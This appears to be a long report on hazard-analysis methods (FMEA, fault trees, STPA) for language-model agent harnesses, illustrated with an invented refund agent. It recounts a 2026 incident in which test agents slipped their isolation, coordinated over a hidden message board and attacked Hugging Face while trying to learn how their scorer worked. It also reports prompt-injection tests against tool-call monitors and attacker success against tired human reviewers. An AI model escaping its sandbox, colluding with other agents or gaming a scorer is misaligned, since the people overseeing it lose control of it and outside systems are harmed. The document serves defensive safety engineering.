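| A necessary action is missing | The agent closes a request without proposing a refund that the customer is owed |
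| The action is unsafe in the circumstances | The agent proposes a refund under a policy that no longer applies |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent proposes a refund before the warehouse has checked the returned item |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent pauses instalments during a dispute and leaves them paused afterwards |

These types resemble the guide words that an analyst can use to define failure modes at the harness. The main difference is that an analyst using guide words looks for outputs that differ from what the designers intended, while an analyst using STPA looks for actions that would be dangerous in the circumstances, even if they are exactly what the designers intended.

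In the case of the outdated policy, the fourth step leads to the agent's process model, which contains the old returns period. The control structure has no means of informing the agent that the policy has changed. A suitable constraint would allow the search tool to return only policies in force. The diagram also shows the refusal going back to the model, which gives the analyst a reason to ask what the model does with it. The constraint here might be that the harness keeps a refused request closed until a person has read it.

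### STPA applied to AI

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to software that uses language models to analyse hazards. The controllers in the study include the language model, the software that validates and votes on its output, and the engineer on call. The study found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a report that goes out with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the software's analysis. An FMEA of the harness could probably have found the missing log entry too, so these results show that STPA is usable here but not that it finds more hazards than FMEA.

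*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA and two related methods to study how people might lose control of AI systems. The researchers considered fault trees and FMEA but wanted methods designed for hazards that arise from interactions. They made this choice before any comparison of results.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on a service's reliability. They found defects, and according to the pilot's published account, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight, Thomas co-wrote the account, and no second team tried another method for comparison.

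### Comparing what the methods find

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report an experiment with 21 students. Three groups of seven analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and listed safety requirements for the software. Each group used a different method for each system, so that each method was used once on each system.

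| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the longest lists and took the longest. It still found slightly more of the reported requirements per hour than FMEA, 23% against 21%. The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, but they are based on only three group results per method.

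The researchers call this share "recall", which normally means the share of a known, complete set. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so each is in effect a method's share of everything the students wrote down. The averages show which groups wrote more, but not how much each group missed. The task also suited fault trees poorly, since analysts normally use them to find combinations of causes, not to list requirements. But the time limit was two hours, so the STPA groups may have had more to add.

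STPA and FMEA gave closer results in a case study by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. The study covered a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically. One researcher applied STPA and another, who had not seen the STPA results, applied FMEA. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21.

The paper counts 13 hazards that both STPA and FMEA found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. In its detailed list, however, the 13 shared FMEA entries match only 11 STPA entries, because some STPA entries are broader. By that list, 11 hazards were found only by STPA, rather than 9.

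The hazards that only one method found are more interesting than the totals:

- Only STPA found that the car could brake without need because of a false signal. Its analyst also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages between components.
- Only FMEA found that the car could fail to switch between automatic and manual braking, and that an attacker could pretend to be a sensor.

It is surprising that FMEA found the hazard in the switch between automatic and manual braking, because under Leveson's argument FMEA would be expected to miss interactions such as a handover between two modes. Sulaman and colleagues did classify two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found as interactions between components, and none of those that only FMEA found. But that is a small difference, and both methods found another three interaction hazards. Neither method found any human errors, possibly because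 the system involves little human input.

The study used one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience and the STPA analyst had about five years of research experience, which may count in STPA's favour. The researchers didn't record how many hours each analysis took. They rated scoring risks as the hard step in FMEA, and finding causes and designing countermeasures as the hard steps in STPA.

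There seems to be no controlled comparison of the two methods on a system that contains a language model. The closest is a study by Rismani and colleagues, who presented both methods to people working on machine learning and collected their opinions, but did not count hazards.

### Widening the older methods

One reply to Leveson is that her argument depends on a narrow definition of failure. Pan and colleagues say that failure definitions for AI systems must cover unacceptable processes, including policy violations and unauthorized actions, as well as wrong outcomes. Under a definition this broad, the outdated policy page counts as a system failure.

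This is correct, but to write the FMEA row for the search tool, somebody still has to think of the requirement that it return only current policies. That is easy once the shop has paid for the shirt. Before then, the analyst needs a prompt to consider how the policy might change, and a broader definition of failure doesn't provide one.

A fault tree can also include unsafe interactions if the analyst knows about them. Suppose the search tool returns an outdated policy that changes the answer in 0.5% of requests. The reviewing instance reads the same page, so it provides no protection, and the new minimal cut set contains only the outdated page and an amount within the limit:

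0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025.

This adds 2.5 wrong refunds a day, more than twice as many as all the causes in the original tree.

Singh's University of Tokyo thesis, *New Safety Analysis method as combination of STAMP & FTA*, combines Leveson's accident model with fault trees. The combined method found every hazard that the conventional method found, plus one caused by a time delay. It gave a higher probability for the top event because it included a cause that the conventional estimate had left out. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists other studies that combine STPA with fault trees or with methods for estimating human error.

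### Scenarios without probabilities

STPA also depends on what the analyst can imagine. The four types make it easier to list unsafe actions, but the analyst still has to work out how each one could happen. According to *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a more formal procedure for this step is more repeatable and often catches unknown flaws, but it has more rules and takes longer to teach. The need for a more formal procedure suggests that the results used to vary with the analyst.

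STPA also has no step for ranking hazards or estimating their likelihood. Touzet and colleagues argue that decisions about trade-offs need estimates as well as scenarios, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk. The refund shop can delete an old policy page without knowing a probability, because deleting it takes almost no work, but it needs one to decide whether a person should read every refused request, since that takes staff time. STPA can lead the shop to consider this review, but the shop would have to check its logs to find out how many requests the rule refuses and how often a payment on the same order follows a refusal.

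## Can a list of failure modes ever be complete?

FMEA, fault trees and STPA all depend on somebody thinking of what could go wrong. With a language model, it may be impossible to think of enough. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, start from the usual formula for risk:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Each f is how often one possible event happens in a year, and each c is how much harm it does. Adding up the terms requires listing the events first, which Gutfraind and Bier think is impractical for systems that use language models, particularly when attackers adapt to the defences.

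One argument against relying on a list of failure modes is that any list will omit some. A language model accepts and can produce almost any text, a small change in its input can change what it does, and no design document states which behaviours it has. Nobody knows how often the omitted failures occur, so the true risk could be far above the total that the analyst calculates, and the list gives no upper limit on the difference.

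### How strong the argument is

An analyst can cover every possible output with a few categories, as the four failure modes at the refund agent's interface do, even though nobody can check every input. A 100-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could take 10^500 forms. The list of four is complete but coarse, because "wrong content" includes both a one-dollar mistake and a very expensive one. Analysts can also list what the agent's tools permit instead of what the model might do.

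Sensitivity to context is less of a problem for measuring an average. Suppose adding "thanks in advance" to a message changes some of the refund agent's proposals. The shop can still measure M, the probability of a wrong proposal, because a random sample of real requests contains such messages in their usual proportion. But the shop would not know which requests to send to a person, and the measurement would be out of date once customers began writing differently.

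Unlike ordinary engineered components, a language model has no complete blueprint of its logic, as Touzet and colleagues point out, because developers fit its internal structure to data. But engineers also learn a component's failure modes from records of past use. The 90% share of open circuits among the amplifier failures came from such records, and a shop with 10,000 requests a day can build up its own quickly. However, a provider may replace a model within a year, while an amplifier may stay in production for decades.

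The claim about the total is correct for the fault tree but not for the risk itself. If the shop's probabilities are right, 0.00011 is roughly a minimum, because routes the tree omits can only add to it. The shop can get a maximum by testing the whole system. If staff check 3,000 random requests from start to finish and find no wrong refund, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.001, which covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of. The checks would take about 250 hours, and the limit would cap the expected loss at 500 dollars a day. Much rarer events would require more tests than the shop could afford.

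### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry argued in the 1970s about whether a list of failure modes could ever be complete. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of a reactor core melting. Its analysts combined fault trees with event trees, which start from one initial fault and branch according to whether each safety system works. According to an NRC statement (1979), letters from a congressman led the commission to set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

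Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing fault trees, but they did not conclude that the method had failed. In their view, analysts have to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

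The group disagreed about whether the study met this standard. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the risk. American reactors had also accumulated several hundred years of combined operation, during which warning signs of unlisted accidents might have begun to appear. Some members therefore thought that missing sequences could raise the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever be confident that a core melt was much less likely than operating experience alone could show.

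The group was more critical of the study's numbers, only partly because of completeness. Lewis and colleagues also objected to thin data, weak treatment of common-cause failures and statistical mistakes. Some errors made the estimated risk too high, since the analysts did not account for people improvising during an accident. The group could not tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low, but was sure that the stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

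EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, replied that the study had underestimated the risk by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and had probably overestimated it. EPRI worked for the companies that ran the reactors, so it had an interest in finding the risk to be low.

Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC use fault trees more widely. Where data were inadequate, they wanted analysts to use the trees to work out how accidents could unfold, without pressure to estimate more than upper and lower limits. They also criticized the NRC for neglecting three contributors that the study had found important: disturbances in normal operation, small leaks of coolant, and human error. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later involved all three.

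The industry kept using the method. EPRI ran a two-year project to develop it, with workshops for its users. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission later updated the first study with a larger one, and in 1989 it appointed a committee of outside experts to review the new study. Lewis and colleagues had called the review of the first study inadequate.

The argument from operating experience is harder to apply to a language model. The refund agent gains experience much faster than a reactor, but each model update makes the old record less useful. The Reactor Safety Study had a similar weakness, because its analysts examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. Some of the 98 lacked a safety feature that had made a certain kind of core melt ten times less likely in one of the two. A shop that borrowed another shop's fault tree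 and its numbers would make the same mistake if its own harness lacked one of the checks in that tree.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that uses triggering conditions, accounts for scenarios that engineers have missed. A scenario is a situation that the vehicle may encounter in use. Engineers sort scenarios into four areas by whether the scenarios are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The examples here are for the refund agent.

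| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: ordinary returns, which the shop has tested | Area 4: odd requests that nobody has considered but the agent handles correctly |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: late parcels, which the agent often gets wrong | Area 3: the outdated policy page, before anyone noticed it |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios as the original part of the standard. Engineers try to find these scenarios through analysis and testing. Finding a scenario moves it from area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to area 2 (known and unsafe). Engineers can then change the design so that the scenario is no longer hazardous, or at least causes harm less often. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they continue until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

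The standard requires different evidence for the two hazardous areas, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. Engineers evaluate the risk of known scenarios directly, but must use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The 3,000 checks of the whole refund system would be such a test.

The size of an area shows the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. If the shop fixed 500 unusual cases that each came up once a decade, it would prevent about 50 wrong proposals a year. In the earlier example, late parcels cause about 105 wrong proposals a day.

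According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not supply the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. The standard is also harder to apply to a language model than to a car, because engineers can define a driving scenario by road type, weather and traffic, but there is no agreed set of features for describing a conversation.

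### Estimating what the list leaves out

There is a simple way to estimate how much a list omits. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing rule estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

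Suppose the refund shop's staff check 10,000 requests, find 200 wrong proposals and sort them by kind. If 10 of the 200 are each the only one of their kind, the next wrong proposal has about a 5% chance (10/200) of being a new kind.

To see why this works, take one of the 200 failures out and ask whether its kind appears among the other 199. For 10 of them it does not, so each of those would have been new to somebody who had seen only the rest. The algebra gives the same answer. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures, n observations miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected share of failures that belong to missed kinds is the sum of

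pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the expected missing share after n − 1 observations, which is almost the same thing.

With 200 failures, the estimate is rough. If another five kinds appeared exactly twice, a common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9%.

The shop can use the 5% to check its fault tree. M already includes failures of new kinds, because the staff counted every wrong proposal. R, the reviewing instance's miss rate, may not, because the shop measured it on planted errors. If the reviewer passes every wrong proposal of a new kind, R rises from 0.1 to

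0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145,

and the tree's total rises from 0.00011 to 0.000155. But the new kinds might also all be under the 50-dollar limit. The total would then be

0.02 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0011,

ten times the original. A list that covers 95% of the failures could therefore miss 90% of the wrong refunds.

The estimate also depends on how finely the staff divide the failures, because no failure is new if they put everything under "wrong content" and every failure is new if they treat each one as unique. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule to estimate how much a sampling process has yet to find, notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the result. The shop should therefore settle on its categories before it counts.

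*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the rule to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too few times for anyone to rely on it there. The shop could use this extension too, since two or three examples of a mistake are too few to measure how often the reviewer misses it.

Discoveries slow down as the common failure modes run out, even if many rare ones remain, so a falling rate of discovery can make a list look more complete than it is. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives an example in which two statisticians treated Shakespeare's known works as a sample of his vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in them.

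There are several kinds of failure for which the rule gives little protection:

- **Severe failures.** The rule counts failures without regard to cost. Suppose that once in a million requests the agent sends the shop's customer records to a stranger, which costs 10 million dollars. Ordinary wrong proposals in a million requests could cost at most one million dollars, even if the shop paid all 20,000 of them.
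- **Rare failures.** A sample of 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including that leak. Because the leak would be a tiny share of all failures, the estimate would be almost the same whether or not it was possible.
- **Newly provoked failures.** The rule assumes repeated draws from one population. A fraudster who discovers a message that fools the model changes the population, and so does a model update.
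- **Unnoticed failures.** The staff can sort only the failures they have found. Customers who receive too much money may not complain, so a record that came from complaints would contain few overpayments.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 is a good test of the argument, because its investigators have described both what happened and what surprised them. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

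The agents got around the isolation through an internal service that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

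Suppose that an analyst had drawn a fault tree in early July, with the top event "an agent under test gains access to an outside system". It could have had an AND gate over three events: an agent tries to get out, the isolation fails, and nobody stops the run in time. The evidence for each branch was available beforehand. In June, METR (2026) had reported that agents on hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions". OpenAI, in its technical report of August 2026, gives the dates of several earlier events:

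| Possible branch | What had happened before the attack |
|---|---|
| An agent gets a task that it can't solve as intended | In May, an agent in training needed files from the internet but had no access |
| The isolation has a gap | In May, agents reached the internet through the software service |
| Agents share what they find | In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board |
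| Staff see an alert but let the run continue | In June, on-call staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that stopping it was not required |

This table benefits from hindsight. OpenAI pieced the events together afterwards, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or did not see its significance. But drawing the branches did not require unusual foresight. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. It took the compromised software service offline on 5 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had started exchanging messages again through another method.

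The analyst would probably have missed other parts of the incident. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she got wrong even though she knew an attack had happened. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answers to their tasks. But the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Most of those that joined the attack wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

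The agents' motive would have made little difference to the fault tree, because "an agent tries to get out" covers any reason for trying. Cooperation would have mattered much more, because it affects how many agents get out. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work separately, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets out, and on average 1.2 do. If they share what they find, hundreds can follow the first one.

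OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. But impossible tasks were probably not rare. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that agents could be more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and when they had worked for longer. An analyst who gave each condition a small probability and multiplied them would have greatly underestimated how likely the incident was.

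The Good-Turing rule would not have helped either, because the failures from earlier models were not a sample of what the new ones would do. Some of the July agents had learned from training runs in which agents had a message board and unintended internet access, and OpenAI found that attempts to probe the infrastructure became more common during part of that training. In a later test, OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the harness and instructions of its public product.

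Both accounts have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on events from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as unusual.

### Incomplete, unreliable and useless

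A list of failure modes is always incomplete if it has to contain every specific way a system can fail. Lewis and colleagues accepted this for reactors, which are far better documented than language models. Critics of listing sometimes fail to separate this conclusion from two others, that the total is unreliable and that the exercise is useless.

Whether an incomplete list makes the total unreliable depends on how much risk the missing entries carry and whether anyone can measure it. The refund shop can check its total against random tests of the whole system. An analyst estimating the probability of the Hugging Face attack in advance could not have done this, so the estimate would have been little better than a guess.

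A failure analysis can still be useful when its total is unreliable. Gutfraind and Bier reject probabilistic risk analysis for these systems but still recommend fault trees and FMEA for finding risks. They also describe a team that went through a catalogue of more than 100 general risk-reduction strategies to address hallucinations in an existing system. The team judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. This figure reflects the team's opinion and is not evidence that any of them reduced hallucinations.

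Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. An analyst who had drawn the tree for the July tests could have recommended such a requirement, for example that a test must stop whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission. The analyst would not have needed to estimate how often that would happen.

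Still, a list can do harm if people treat it as complete. *The Statistical Compass* warns that people easily mistake what they have not seen for what does not exist. The refund shop can guard against this by adding an event U, "the shop pays a wrong refund by a route not listed here", under the top OR gate of its tree. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit for the whole system is 0.001 and the listed routes account for 0.00011, so U could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.0009. Up to 89% of the risk could lie outside the list, and the shop would need more tests to lower that figure.

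## Assuming the model may do anything its tools allow

The refund shop can't list every way its model might go wrong, so its total of 0.00011 may be too low. The analyst can avoid this problem by assuming that the model will do the worst thing its tools allow, and giving every basic event that depends on the model a probability of 1. The analysis then covers only the actions that the harness permits and the ordinary software and hardware that limit them. FMEA and fault trees suit these parts much better than they suit the model, because a spending limit, like a valve, has only a few ways to fail.

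Some security researchers start from the same assumption. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with mathematically proven limits on an agent's tool calls, and its threat model reads, "We assume the attack succeeds and the model does whatever the text says." *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) treats the model that runs the agent as a possible attacker. A designer can assume this without believing that the model is hostile. Gutfraind and Bier point out that engineers build lifts stronger than they need to be, which saves them from predicting exactly how people will use the lifts.

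### From a probability to a maximum loss

In the shop's tree, (M AND R AND G) OR D, the analyst now sets M, R and G to 1. G has to be 1 as well, because a model under a fraudster's control would keep every proposal within the 50-dollar limit. The top event then has a probability of 1, so the tree is no longer useful for estimating how often the shop pays a wrong refund. But the shop still can't lose more than

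50 dollars × 10,000 requests = 500,000 dollars a day.

This figure holds only if the harness pays at most once per request and the shop receives no more than its usual 10,000 requests. Otherwise, the harness could pay a hundred refunds for one order if the model proposed them, or a fraudster could send more requests. A limit on the day's total deals with both problems. If the harness refuses any refund that would take the total above 5,000 dollars, the shop can lose at most that much a day through refunds, however many the model proposes.

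The original tree gave an average loss of at most 55 dollars a day, about a ninetieth of the 5,000 dollars. The shop needs the 55-dollar figure to decide whether a reviewing instance is worth its cost, and the 5,000-dollar figure to decide whether it could absorb the loss if its values for M and R were wrong. If the provider replaces the model, the shop would have to measure M again, but the 5,000 dollars would stay the same.

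The same reasoning applies to the agent's other tools:

| Permitted action | Worst result | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a refund | The shop pays 5,000 dollars a day that it does not owe | The 50-dollar rule and the daily total |
| Look up an order | The model reads any customer's order | A permission that covers only the current customer's orders |
| Write to the customer | The customer receives a false or harmful message | Fixed message templates |

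### When the limit itself fails

The shop can now draw a fault tree with the top event "the shop pays more than 5,000 dollars through the agent in one day". The probabilities are invented:

| Symbol | Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | The server that keeps the day's total stops responding | 0.001 per day |
| F | The harness pays anyway when it cannot read the total | 0.01 |
| L | An employee sets the limit wrongly | 0.0002 per day |

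The top event is (C AND F) OR L, which gives 0.00001 + 0.0002 = 0.00021 per day, or about once in 13 years. The shop can find C in its server logs and L in its record of changes, and it can test F by switching the server off.

Some faults in the limit cannot be given a failure rate. Suppose the 50-dollar rule accepts a refund of minus 1,000 dollars, which lowers the day's total and makes room for more payments. No honest request would expose this fault, but the analyst assumes that the model does its worst, so the fault counts as a certain failure for as long as it exists. The rule is small enough to test completely. There are 5,000 allowed amounts in cents and 500,000 possible totals, so a full test checks about 2.5 billion combinations, plus a range of amounts that the rule should refuse. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach on a harness with a few fixed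 levels of trust. Because the set of levels is finite, the paper proves by enumeration that no untrusted input can authorize an action.

The protection a monitor gives depends heavily on how well it checks tool calls. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four versions of a monitor that approves or blocks these calls against 33 working attack variants, such as extra email recipients and disguised web addresses. A monitor that checked only which tool the agent was using let 27 through. Simple checks on the details of each call let 18 through, more careful checks let 6 through, and permissions specific to the current task let only 1 through. In simulation, the simple and careful checks performed equally well against attackers who did not vary the details, so routine testing could miss the difference.

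A limit also restricts only the actions it checks. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which three tools produced an effect that a rule was meant to restrict, but the rule never checked those tools. The refund agent could bypass its limit in a similar way if it had a tool for sending replacement parcels, which cost money but do not count towards the day's total. The shop should add this to the tree as a fourth basic event.

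### Two models behind a monitor

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the monitors with two small open models on 13 tasks, in each of which the model read something containing a malicious instruction. They did 156 attack runs for each combination of model and defence. The monitor in this table is the one with task-specific permissions. The prompt-based defence marks outside text as untrusted and uses a detector for hidden instructions.

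| Result | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded, no defence | 66% | 86% |
| Model proposed the attacker's action, with the monitor | 64% | 84% |
| Attack succeeded, with the monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Attack succeeded, with the prompt-based defence | 10% | 0% |

The models were as easy to fool with the monitor as without it, but the monitor blocked nearly everything they proposed as a result. All the remaining successes came from one task, in which the model wrote a false report about a pressure reading. For the larger model, the 7.7% is 12 runs, every run of that task.

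The prompt-based defence did better than the monitor on the larger model. In simulations, the researchers had assumed that a persistent attacker would eventually defeat such defences every time, but their results with this model do not support that. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the detector might do better. The monitor may not always stop more attacks, but its protection does not depend on how the model responds to an attack, so the shop would not have to establish that protection again for each new model.

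### Fixed requirements beside probabilities

Nuclear regulators have long set requirements that do not depend on how likely an accident is. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) calls this the deterministic approach, in which the regulator considers a set of challenges to safety and decides how plants must deal with them. A probabilistic approach covers more challenges and ranks them by risk. The NRC wanted to use the probabilistic approach more, but as a complement to the fixed requirements.

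Touzet and colleagues give examples of both approaches from the five industries they compared:

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive a major coolant leak even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens too | Annual probability of core damage |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of severity and likelihood |
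| Banking | Regulators test whether a bank would survive a severe recession | Losses at a given confidence level |
| Cybersecurity | Engineers score known weaknesses by severity, mostly ignoring the chance of an attack | Expected yearly loss in dollars |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers must show with verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

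The Navy's programme does not accept probability estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for assuming that software will fail. In a 1993 policy on digital reactor controls, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission required applicants to analyse each postulated common-cause failure. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of protection. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires this analysis but lets applicants use risk estimates in it.

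The Simplex architecture for control systems is closer to the refund agent. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes it as letting an advanced controller that is hard to verify run only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. A later version works even when engineers can't see inside the advanced controller.

Touzet and colleagues think some AI risks are severe enough to need guarantees of this kind, but doubt that current models make such guarantees possible. They argue that nobody can write a finite list of the accidents a general-purpose model might cause, and that a model may find ways around a safety rule. The first objection matters little for the daily limit, because the shop does not need to know why the model proposed a payment. The second is more serious for complicated limits, such as the isolation that OpenAI's agents got around in the Hugging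 Face incident.

### Tools that run code

The list of permitted actions is short only if each tool does something narrow. Suppose the shop lets the agent run any program on its server so that it can analyse sales. This adds one entry to the list, but that entry covers everything a program can do there, perhaps even changing the day's total. The list is then as open-ended as the model's text. The proofs in *L3M* do not cover an unrestricted tool for running commands.

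The shop could instead run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach only the files and network addresses the shop lists, and leave the payment service off the list. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the agent writes its code in the programming language Scala, and the compiler checks the code's permissions before the code runs. But a sandbox or a compiler is a much larger program than a spending limit, so it has more ways to fail and nobody can test it completely.

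Narrow tools can also do harm in combination. The refund agent can look up orders and write to customers, so it could send one customer's address to another. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that each call can look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe. Listing every sequence quickly becomes impractical, because ten tools allow 720 sequences of three calls even if the agent never repeats a tool.

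*ChainCaps* (2026) avoids this by restricting where data may go. Each value carries a record of its allowed destinations, and anything the agent makes from several values may go only to destinations allowed for all of them. A summary of confidential salaries and public news is therefore as restricted as the salaries. This does not help if the restrictions are wrong or if a tool has effects that the software can't detect.

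### Harm done by permitted words

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a faulty heater, and the agent replies that the heater is safe to use. The agent is allowed to write to customers, and a spending limit would not prevent the harm. The proofs in *L3M* have the same gap, because they establish what a tool call can do, not whether the model should have made it.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further checks on the details of tool calls can't remove cases like the false pressure report. They rate the severity of writing a file at 3 out of 10, whatever the file contains, which is probably too low if an engineer relies on the pressure reading. They acknowledge this and suggest that operators who are more worried about false content send such files to a person sooner.

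The shop could allow only fixed messages in which the harness fills in the amount. It could then read every possible message in advance, but it would lose much of the benefit it wanted from a language model. If the agent writes freely, the worst case has no useful limit, and the shop must again measure how often the messages are wrong.

### What the limits cost

The daily total includes correct refunds as well as wrong ones. If 3,000 of the 10,000 daily requests deserve a refund, and the average refund is 20 dollars, the shop owes 60,000 dollars a day. A limit of 5,000 dollars would stop payments after 250 refunds, which would take about two hours.

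The shop could reduce this problem by handling separately the refunds that ordinary code can confirm. If the warehouse has scanned the returned item in time and the amount matches the price paid, the harness can pay without relying on the model's judgement. The 5,000 dollar limit would then cover only the remaining cases, such as late parcels. If that was still too little, the shop would have to raise the limit and accept a larger worst-case loss.

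Control engineers have a similar problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck in systems that pair them with machine learning. For agents, the measured effect of security measures on task completion varies. Aljumaily and colleagues cite an earlier system, CaMeL, that solved 77% of a set of test tasks with its security rules, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In their own tests, the larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without the monitor. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked unauthorized actions that the model took even when it wasn't under attack. However, these were 13 short tasks, and the researchers could write the permissions for each one, whereas real customers ask for things that nobody planned for.

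Gutfraind and Bier add that overlapping safety systems can create new ways to fail. For example, the harness should block a refund when it can't read the day's total, so a server fault that makes the total unreadable stops every refund that must be checked against the limit.

### The person who approves

When the agent reaches its daily limit, the harness could pass further refunds to an employee for approval. The employee is then another component whose errors depend on context.

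Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who must approve a model's requests, using assumed figures. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, and each earlier request multiplies that rate by 0.93, so after ten requests the reviewer catches only 44%. With a reviewer but no monitor, a model controlled by an attacker got a severe action approved in every run. Even without fatigue or the effect of repeated requests, it succeeded in 92.6% of runs, because it could make many attempts and each had a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer. Limiting the number of approval requests helped. The attacker succeeded in 17.3% of runs with one request per run and 97.8% with eight.

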